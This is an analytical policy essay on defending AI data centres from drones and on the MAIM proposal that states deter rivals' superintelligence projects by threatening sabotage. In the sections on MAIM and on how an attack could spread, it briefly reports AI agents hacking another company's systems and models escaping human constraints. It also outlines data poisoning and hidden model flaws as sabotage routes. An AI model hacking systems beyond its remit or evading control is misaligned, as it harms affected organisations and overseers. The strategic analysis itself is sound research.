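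Bernard argues in *Private Industry Needs Anti-Drone Defenses Too* that the government cannot put military air defences at every refinery, power plant and factory, so owners need permission to use basic defences of their own. This might work for jamming a small drone over a remote campus. It would be riskier near an airport, where several companies might jam or fire without knowing what the others were doing. Owners could instead pay for sensors that feed into a government network, and public officials would decide whether to fire.

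In 2025, before the Gulf strikes, Beaver's *Congress Should Stop Researching Data Center Threats and Start Protecting Them* proposed a legal security requirement for data centres and asked Congress to consider paying some of the cost. *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026) reports that American defence bills for 2027 contain many measures against drones. These measures fall far short of a duty to defend private data centres.

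CSIS would rely more on deterrence. It wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself. It also calls for better intelligence sharing and suggests the government could act as a backup insurer. The declaration might discourage a country at peace with the United States. It would probably have made less difference in March, because Iran was already at war with the United States and attacking its bases.

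Russia puts the burden of protecting critical infrastructure on owners. A decree President Putin signed in late August lets the state temporarily take over such infrastructure if the operator fails to protect it, including from drones. Owners can reasonably object that they did not start the war and have no means of stopping a large drone attack.

There is a good case for taxpayers and owners to share the cost of protection. Companies have less reason to avoid dangerous places if taxpayers cover everything, but owners left to pay for it all will probably spend too little, because much of the harm from an outage falls on customers and the public. The question is simpler in the UAE, where the national security adviser controls G42 and the state and the developer are closely connected. The American partners are private companies, however, and neither they nor the UAE have said who will pay for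 the interceptors.

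## The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper from March 2025, argues that the largest AI projects should stay vulnerable to attack, so that no country dares to use one to dominate the others. Protecting AI clusters with walls, tunnels and air defences works against this aim. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

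Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a condition in which no state attempts a monopoly on superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They think a state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons and defences faster than any rival could respond, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. Rivals would also be in danger if the developer lost control of the system. A government that saw a rival getting close would therefore fear for its survival and try to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

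Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, they argue that a country could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one this way.

### From spying to missile strikes

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of measures that a worried state could climb:

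1. Spies find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data, the model or the training process, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

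The paper also proposes ways to keep sabotage from turning into a general war. It says governments should explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance, so that a rival can tell when an attack is limited. They should build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should also learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots, first by spying and later through agreed inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

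MAIM is partly a prediction and partly advice, and critics have complained that the paper blurs the two. The advice could be bad even if the prediction is right, for example if states did sabotage each other's projects but started a war by doing so.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a government can tolerate its rival's missiles as long as the rival doesn't launch them, but under MAIM it would sabotage the rival's AI project while the rival was still building it.

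| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Sabotage of AI projects (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| Response | Retaliation afterwards | Sabotage beforehand |
| Warning | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Spies have to judge what is happening inside a data centre |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its AI project, and more if the conflict grows |

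*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to contrast nuclear rivalry with an AI race. In its nuclear model, a country needs a larger gain to justify striking first when war would be more destructive, and a rival's reliable second strike raises that threshold further. The loser of an AI race has no second strike in the model because the paper assumes the winner dominates in every field, and the result depends heavily on this assumption.

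In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear trigger, an obvious culprit and near-certain retaliation. They think MAIM lacks most of them and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard because a state that sabotages a project is not retaliating, so it does not need to survive a first strike or know who attacked it. They add that a developer expecting sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it will never find out who did it.

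Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that it does not need a second strike. But anonymity is more of a problem than they allow, because the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are supposed to warn the rival. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers and start again.

### Whether governments fear for their survival

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superior AI would let one nuclear power disarm another. He argues in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a disarming strike would be too complex to trust without a real-world test, and that the defender could use decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If so, China and the United States could each survive the other's lead in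 AI and would have less reason to risk a war over it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think an American monopoly on powerful AI could frighten rivals into a preventive attack, even though it might never give the United States decisive power over them. They also point out that researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

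There is some evidence that this fear has reached official circles in China. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

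The essay supports only part of the case for MAIM. It is about humans losing control of AI, which could be a reason to stop any country's project, including a Chinese one. It is weaker evidence that Chinese leaders expect the United States to use superintelligence to conquer them. A journal essay also does not show that they have decided to attack data centres.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND before the Qiushi essay, says most reports agree that Chinese officials see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also finds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same book as Fearon's chapter, suggests that Beijing might be content to let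 American companies get there first and then copy them. A country with that plan would want American laboratories to keep running so that it could spy on them.

American politicians talk more about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project. Such statements could convince a rival that the United States wants the kind of dominance MAIM is meant to prevent, even if they are aimed mostly at American voters and investors.

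### Seeing a dangerous project

A state can stop a rival's AI project in time only if it knows about it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives examples of a false alarm and a missed threat. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might fail to notice a new kind of model and do nothing until China was far ahead.

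The essay gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are easy to count but are only a rough guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because better methods had made up for limited computing.
- A breakthrough could happen faster than a government can understand it.
- At least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, many at several sites, so there is a lot to watch.
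- Spying to judge a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its technology, so it could raise tensions by itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Security at most AI companies is also "remarkably lax", and intelligence agencies already have reason to watch them. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM.

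That last point is fair, but it does not help MAIM work. The reply about lax security is better, though it works better for one side than the other. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although Chinese companies publish many of their models. China may therefore be able to see an American project well enough to threaten it, and the United States has the lead. An American government would be less sure what it was seeing in China.

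Satellites can show how big a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Google's experiments with training over slow links between regions suggest that the size of one site may also become a less reliable guide to the scale of a training run.

### Where the line would be

Unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single event, an AI project can advance gradually as a company adds a few more chips or hands a little more research to its models, with no step that is obviously dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances and to arrive much later in some fields than in others, so no single moment would justify an attack.

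Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold for disrupting a rival's AI project. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing their successors with full autonomy. "AI-assisted" research, in which people still direct the work, would not meet their threshold.

That distinction has become harder to apply. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. A company could let its models run nearly all its experiments while a few employees still approved the results. Its rival might call this full autonomy, while the company would say its staff were in charge.

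The second defence of MAIM is that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no country has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*: Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO never shot any down.

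Those threats concern acts that every government recognises as hostile, whereas training an AI model is a normal business activity. Until governments tell each other which kinds of research they would not tolerate, a vague threat could easily alarm a rival that was doing nothing unusual, or fail to deter the one project they fear.

### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr's main objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier projects depend on chips from a fragile supply chain and on a few enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground.

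The number of sites an attacker would have to disable depends partly on the aim. Disabling a site or two might be enough to interrupt one training run. To stop a whole country from developing advanced AI, the attacker would have to deal with all the other sites as well, since even the largest hold only a small share of total computing power.

A cyberattack is the main alternative to bombing. It is cheaper, need not kill anyone, and may be deniable. It could also reach a company's clusters in several states at once if they shared software. Delaney suggests a rival could plant a hidden flaw in a model, or claim to have done so. Either way, the developer might have to spend weeks checking a model it wanted to use for military work.

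Cyberattacks also have disadvantages. The attacker cannot be sure in advance how much damage an attack will do, and defenders can fix the vulnerability once they find it. Engineers can often restore software and reload a saved checkpoint, whereas they would have to replace burnt chips. An attack on a power plant could also cut power to hospitals and homes. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so the United States might not treat an attack as minor just because it involved no missiles.

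Mueller identifies a trade-off at every rung of the ladder. A large missile attack on the United States would be impossible to hide, and American nuclear and conventional forces do a lot to deter one. Smaller or more secret attacks are harder to deter but likely to achieve less. The kinds of sabotage a rival could most believably threaten are therefore the ones an AI company could most easily survive.

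### How long the effect would last

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a company could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training to another one. Delaney later wrote that MAIM would count as real only if the attacks delayed American AI development by at least six months.

Delaying a training run for long would take a great deal of damage if the developer had a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere. Suppose a run has 90 days left. To delay it by 180 days, an attacker would have to destroy two-thirds of all the chips the developer could use for it. With 30 days left, the attacker would have to destroy six-sevenths of them for the same delay. The researchers and their knowledge would survive unless the attacker also targeted people.

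Hendrycks and Khoja answer that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips "for months or years", which would hold back every later project. This seems right for a loss of Taiwan's fabs, though that loss would leave existing clusters running and damage the whole world economy. They also say that MAIM only has to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until governments can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

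Even a delay of a few months may be useful as a threat. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the gap is still about that size, a six-month delay could erase the American lead, as long as China kept working. But the small gap also makes the threat harder for the United States to accept, because it would suspect China of using safety as an excuse to catch up.

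### Whether the target would back down

In a March 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND argued that a country that stops its AI project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. A government that reasons this way has little to lose by continuing despite the threat.

A calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a government gains 100 if its project succeeds and nothing if it stops the project. If a rival sabotages the project, the government gains nothing and suffers an extra loss, such as damaged buildings or a wider conflict. The threat deters the government only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 100 ÷ (100 + extra loss).

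| Extra loss from sabotage | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 0 | Even near-certain sabotage is not enough |
| 10 | More than 91% |
| 100 | More than 50% |
| 400 | More than 20% |

The first row of the table is the RAND researchers' case. A threat that includes a serious risk of war would be closer to the last row, and might deter even if the sabotage itself was unlikely to work, but the rival would have to be willing to run the same risk. The table also assumes that stopping is safe. If the government expects its rival to keep going and win, stopping could be worse than being sabotaged, and no threat of this kind would deter it.

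Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat can be useful even if it does not stop every project. A determined developer would still have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. Delaney adds that a country worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI, which would make a deal easier.

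In the simplest model in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China each choose once whether to cooperate. Cooperation by both brings the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage and neither is deterred, unlike the restraint that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope for. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as AI that escapes human control.

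Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%, while raising each by ten would increase it to 39%.

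### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody has tried to stop a frontier AI project by force. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes.

| Attack | Damage | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Destroyed a reactor that was nearly finished | Disputed; Iraq never rebuilt the reactor | Began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
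| Stuxnet, a computer worm, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Broke about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Estimates range from almost none to two years | Replaced the machines and expanded enrichment |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Severely damaged the main enrichment sites | Early estimates ranged from a few months to two years | Fired missiles at an American base in Qatar and suspended cooperation with inspectors |

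Osirak is the hardest case to judge. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when a much larger war and then United Nations inspections ended the programme.

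Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for the second rung of the MAIM ladder. It made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Iran did not start a war over the attack, but its output of enriched uranium kept rising, and American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on US banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, set the programme back far more than Stuxnet had. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat of sabotage can lead to agreements. Iran may be an example, although economic sanctions probably did more to make it negotiate.

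The 2025 strikes did much more physical damage than Stuxnet, but they also left inspectors unable to account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Three months later, Hendrycks and Khoja cited the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as an example of the pre-emption they had in mind. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and Iranian drones were hitting Amazon's data centres.

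Israel destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007 and said nothing about it in public for years. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. Israel's silence may have helped by sparing the Syrian government a public humiliation. This case favors secrecy, whereas MAIM relies on states making their threats clear.

These cases show that sabotage can delay a programme, and that a determined government often uses the delay to hide its work better. They are weak evidence about a contest between the United States and China, because none of the targets had nuclear weapons and all were far weaker than their attackers. A nuclear programme also depends on a small stock of special material and a few unusual plants, while a large AI company has many data centres and can use its chips for a wide range of purposes.

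### What 2026 changed

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that most people would see a missile attack on a data centre as "beyond the pale". Iran, Russia and Ukraine have since carried out such attacks openly, and none led to the use of nuclear weapons. Ukraine's attacks are the most informative because they put half of Yandex's Russian data centres out of action, and Russia is a nuclear power. Bombing a data centre is now less shocking than it was, which makes the threat easier to believe.

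The data-centre strikes in the war between Russia and Ukraine don't show that China could safely bomb an AI campus in Texas. Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, so an attack on Yandex was a much smaller escalation than a first strike between two countries at peace would be. No nuclear power attacked another's data centres, and neither side was trying to stop a frontier AI project. The strikes were also a poor deterrent, since Ukraine hit back in October and Russia was still striking Ukrainian data centres in December.

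The change in cyberattack capability may be more important. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

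This makes it much more plausible that a state could break into a rival's AI company, and smaller states or private groups may soon be able to try. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Breaking in is also only the first step towards delaying a project by months.

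The target could still have the advantage over the attacker. A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project is probably behind in AI, so it would be attacking with weaker models than its target could use for defence. It might do better to attack early, before the gap grew, but then it would have less evidence that the project was dangerous. Cheap attacks would also make it harder to know who was responsible. If a criminal group damaged an American training run, the US government might blame the Chinese government.

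### Staying vulnerable or becoming resilient

Several researchers would rather make sabotage pointless than make the threat of it more credible. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep level with its rivals in AI, watch them closely, and disperse and protect its data centres. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a resilient AI industry and ways to counter whatever new weapons a rival's AI produces.

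Patell and Guest propose reducing rivals' fear of American AI. The United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, backed by public commitments, changes in how its government uses AI, or rules built into the models. They admit that such promises are hard to believe, since a country with overwhelming power could break them and its leaders might change. But a rival would probably be unsure whether AI could bring such power, and whether the United States would gain it or use it for conquest, so a modest improvement in trust might be enough to prevent an attack.

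Putting a training cluster in a mountain or dividing it among ten sites protects it from drones, but weakens MAIM by making the cluster harder for a rival to stop. G42's reported plan to disperse and partly bury its campus in the UAE is a sensible response to Iranian attacks. If an American company did the same with its most advanced project, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the company was worried about drones or preparing to race ahead where they could no longer interfere.

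## Whether vulnerable clusters and chip plants make war more likely

If China's leaders thought an American AI project would soon be too well protected to stop, they would have a reason to attack it while they still could. Political scientists have long studied the same problem with armies and nuclear missiles. A confrontation has crisis stability if neither side gains by striking first. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union said they would seek this stability by giving priority to nuclear weapons that could survive an attack. Katzke and Futerman start from that statement in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) and argue that a race to superintelligence would undermine crisis stability, because a rival might see grounds to attack data centres and chip plants before the other side finished its project.

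### Why states that prefer peace may still fight

War destroys lives and money, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why governments sometimes fail to reach one. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to enforce a truce.

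An advantage to striking first can lead to war if it is large enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If the first to strike has a 70% chance of winning, each side expects 60 from attacking. No division of 100 gives both sides 60, so at least one of them always has a reason to attack. If the first striker's chance is only 55%, each expects 45, and any split that gives both at least 45 can last.

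Vulnerable training clusters create little of this first-strike advantage. An exposed nuclear missile gives an enemy reason to strike first because the strike can destroy a weapon that would be used to retaliate. But a country that lost its training clusters could still bomb its attacker's clusters. The exception is computing that armed forces need to fight back, such as a cloud site that runs their targeting software.

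Preventive war is the more serious worry. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance next year, and the prize is again worth 100 and the cost of fighting is 10. Fighting is worth 50 to the state now but will be worth only 10 next year, so its rival will then need to offer only 10 to avoid a war. The rival could promise 50 today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. To prevent a war now, it would have to hand over the other 40 in advance.

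In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russia's army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks.

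A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the theory to superintelligence. The author thinks a country that developed it alone would more likely than not become so strong that nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. Rivals might then fight even if they would happily have accepted a share of the benefits.

Fearon has since given a reason to think the danger is smaller. In his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If nuclear weapons give the same protection to a country that falls behind in AI, its position gets only a little worse and it has less reason to fight early. The two arguments use the same theory but differ on how much power superintelligence would bring.

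### A simple model of the decision

A state considering a strike on a rival's AI project can ask four things:

- *s*, the chance that the strike works
- *q*, the chance that the project will otherwise do the harm the state fears
- *L*, the size of that harm
- *K*, the cost of striking, including retaliation

It gains by striking if *s* × *q* × *L* is greater than *K*. The table shows how large *q* must be for this to hold when *L* is 100. All the numbers are illustrative.

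| Chance the strike works | Strike pays if *K* = 20 | Strike pays if *K* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | *q* above 0.27 | *q* above 0.8 |
| 0.5 | *q* above 0.4 | Never |
| 0.25 | *q* above 0.8 | Never |

A war between nuclear powers belongs in the last column or well beyond it, but a cyberattack may cost the attacker very little. If *K* is 1, an attack with a 5% chance of success is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.2. This is why Karl Mueller, in the same book as Fearon's chapter, warns that good defences may not discourage low-cost attacks.

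These quantities are leaders' beliefs, and any of them can be wrong. Rendall and colleagues suggest that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps *q* low. They find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but they note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba.

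Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios for RAND in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They judge war unlikely. They also think a state that already had a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) would be more likely to attack to keep it than other states would be to attack to prevent such a monopoly. One possible reason, in terms of the model, is that the leader might have better weapons, which would mean a higher *s* and a lower *K*.

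Based on that RAND study, the newsletter Import AI argues that experts who convince politicians that AI will be enormously powerful may improve policy, but may also make an attack more likely.

The model leaves out several possibilities. A strike may only delay the harm, and a failed one could make the target work faster and less carefully. The attacker may have better options, such as spying, copying or negotiating. The target can change its own behaviour, and the attacker can wait for better evidence.

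### Protection and the closing window

The option of waiting matters most when a country starts to protect its clusters. Suppose another state puts *q* at 0.45 today but expects its spies to find out within a year whether the project is dangerous (*q* = 0.9) or harmless (*q* = 0), with both findings equally likely. Any harm is more than a year away, and a strike now has a 50% chance of working. As before, *L* is 100 and *K* is 20.

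| What the target is doing | Expected gain from striking now | Expected gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Building protection that will cut *s* to 0.25 within the year | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The state waits if the target does nothing, and half the time it never attacks, but if the target starts digging tunnels, the state attacks immediately, on worse evidence than it would have had by waiting. Once finished, the protection would have made a strike less attractive than before, so the danger comes from the months of construction.

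Israel's decisions about whether to attack nuclear programmes give some idea of how strong this pressure is. Israel said it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 because the reactor would soon be running, and bombing it after that would have spread radiation over Baghdad. In 2012 Israel's defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was about to enter a "zone of immunity" by moving uranium enrichment into a mountain at Fordow. Israel did not attack that year, partly because the United States objected, and American bombers hit Fordow in 2025. A closing window evidently adds to the pressure to attack, but governments do not always act on it.

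Hendrycks and Khoja, who advise against such hardening, suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leaders' models. That risk does not justify leaving ordinary data centres exposed to drones. A country could reduce the danger by protecting its sites early, while rivals still put *q* well below 0.4 and have no reason to strike at either level of protection. It could also avoid a sudden programme that looks like preparation for a race by spreading its computing across several sites for commercial reasons, as Microsoft and Google are already doing.

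### China and Taiwan's fabs

American companies depend on Taiwan for nearly all their accelerators, while export controls keep most of the best ones out of China. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in 2025 that this imbalance makes an attack on TSMC more attractive to Beijing, and that China should be allowed to depend on the same fabs as everyone else. Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

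Sacks doubts that chips would drive the decision. And if Beijing plans to copy American AI, as Mueller suggests it might, stopping TSMC would cut off the chips that AI depends on.

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went to war out of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer, and the Japanese navy was drawing down its reserves every month. China is under less of this pressure because its accelerators keep working for years and its own fabs are making more.

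That growing output has opposite effects on the risk of war, because it makes China less afraid of falling behind but also better able to manage without Taiwan. In the table below, which also uses invented numbers, American companies get 100 units of new computing a year, 90 of them from Taiwan.

| China's yearly output | Before an attack | After Taiwan's fabs stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | America leads by 96 | America leads by 6 |
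| 30 | America leads by 70 | China leads by 20 |
| 80 | America leads by 20 | China leads by 70 |

The attack shifts the balance by 90 in every row. If China's output is 4, it has the most to fear from American AI, but after an attack it would still be behind and severely short of chips. If its output is 80, it could bear the loss, but an American lead of 20 is hardly worth a war. An attack makes the most sense in the middle case, where China is still far behind before the attack but could already cope without Taiwan.

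The table overstates what an attack would achieve because it counts only new chips, and existing American clusters would keep running. It also leaves out retaliatory bombing of China's fabs. TSMC's plants in Arizona reduce the motive further, because China could stop them only by attacking American soil. In theory, China also has a reason to attack before those plants are ready, but no public evidence shows that Beijing sees it that way.

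### How an attack could spread

Nuclear forces may deter a large missile attack on American or Chinese AI sites, but a government needs another way to deter smaller attacks. Mueller thinks that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to both sides' industries. The defender would then have to threaten something the attacker values more than AI, and carrying out that threat would widen the war.

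Mueller notes that a government can make retaliation more believable by putting likely targets near civilians. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the opposite advice, to build far from cities. This protects more people if deterrence fails, but it also makes a strike easier to consider.

An attacker could avoid American territory by hitting an American-owned site abroad, such as Stargate UAE. This would probably be less risky than a strike on Texas, but it would achieve less, because most of the computing is in the United States. It could still draw the host country and its allies into the conflict, which is why UNIDIR worries about strikes on neutral states.

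Governments could also misjudge each other's strength. Before their war in 1904, Russia was almost certain it would beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight. A secret AI model may be even harder to assess than an army. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems.

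Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry in *Against racing to AGI* that nuclear powers will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously and will have less time for diplomacy. Hacking by AI agents could be one such sign. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked systems at Hugging Face, another American AI company. If the victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to work out whether an American company had made a mistake or the American government had attacked. Mueller worries less about accidents because he thinks history is strong evidence that wars do not start that way. A false alarm would matter more if leaders already had a reason to fight.

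### Whether the 2026 attacks made data centres ordinary targets

In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the historian of strategy Phillips O'Brien (2026) says the strikes on Yandex almost certainly show what states will consider an effective and legitimate target from now on. He expects attacks on data centres in conflicts short of war as well. He also takes Russia's efforts to play down the damage as a sign that it is worried, but Russia would probably say the same if the damage really were small.

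RUSI's *Times Radio Tech Report* (2026) likewise calls data centres potentially legitimate military targets and says the United States has hit them in Iran. But legitimacy depends on what each site does. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) discusses attempts by both Russia and Ukraine to justify their attacks. If a government feels it has to explain why a particular data centre was a military target, it has not accepted that all data centres are.

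O'Brien is probably right about wars already under way, where three states have now openly struck data centres. There is much less evidence for his forecast about conflicts short of war. The attempted arson in Vilnius may be an early case, though its target was probably satellite equipment. Familiarity may reduce the diplomatic consequences of attacking a data centre, but it does little to reduce the risk that a nuclear power will retaliate.

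### A pact not to attack data centres

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in December 1988 not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action meant to damage each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. The agreement provides for no inspectors or penalties, yet there has been no confirmed violation, even during the fighting of 1999 and 2025.

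A similar pact between the United States and China could cover large AI clusters. Having to break a public promise would be one more reason not to strike, and the yearly exchange would give officials a regular occasion to talk. Mazarr's proposal for a mutual promise of restraint could take this form.

The comparison with nuclear facilities is weak in some important ways. Bombing a reactor can spread radiation across a border, so India and Pakistan each had a selfish reason to hold back. A burning data centre poses no such danger to the attacker. Nuclear sites are also few and change slowly, whereas companies open new data centres all the time and move military work between them. Neither government would want to protect computers that were helping its enemy fight.

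Cyberattacks would be harder to ban because the attacker can deny them. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including Russia, agreed at the United Nations on a voluntary norm against cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

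A pact would also not remove the motive for a preventive strike. If China came to believe that an American project threatened its survival, a promise not to attack the project would be relatively easy to break. The pact would be most useful for preventing attacks with lower stakes, such as retaliation during a crisis. Governments could start by banning peacetime attacks and attacks on clouds that serve mainly civilians.

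### Monitoring large clusters

Better information might prevent an attack based on a mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the book by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Civilian and military systems use the same chips and often do the same things, so inspectors would have to see commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading governments and companies form a kind of cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This would help with weapons but might not cover a project to build superintelligence, which could be entirely civilian.

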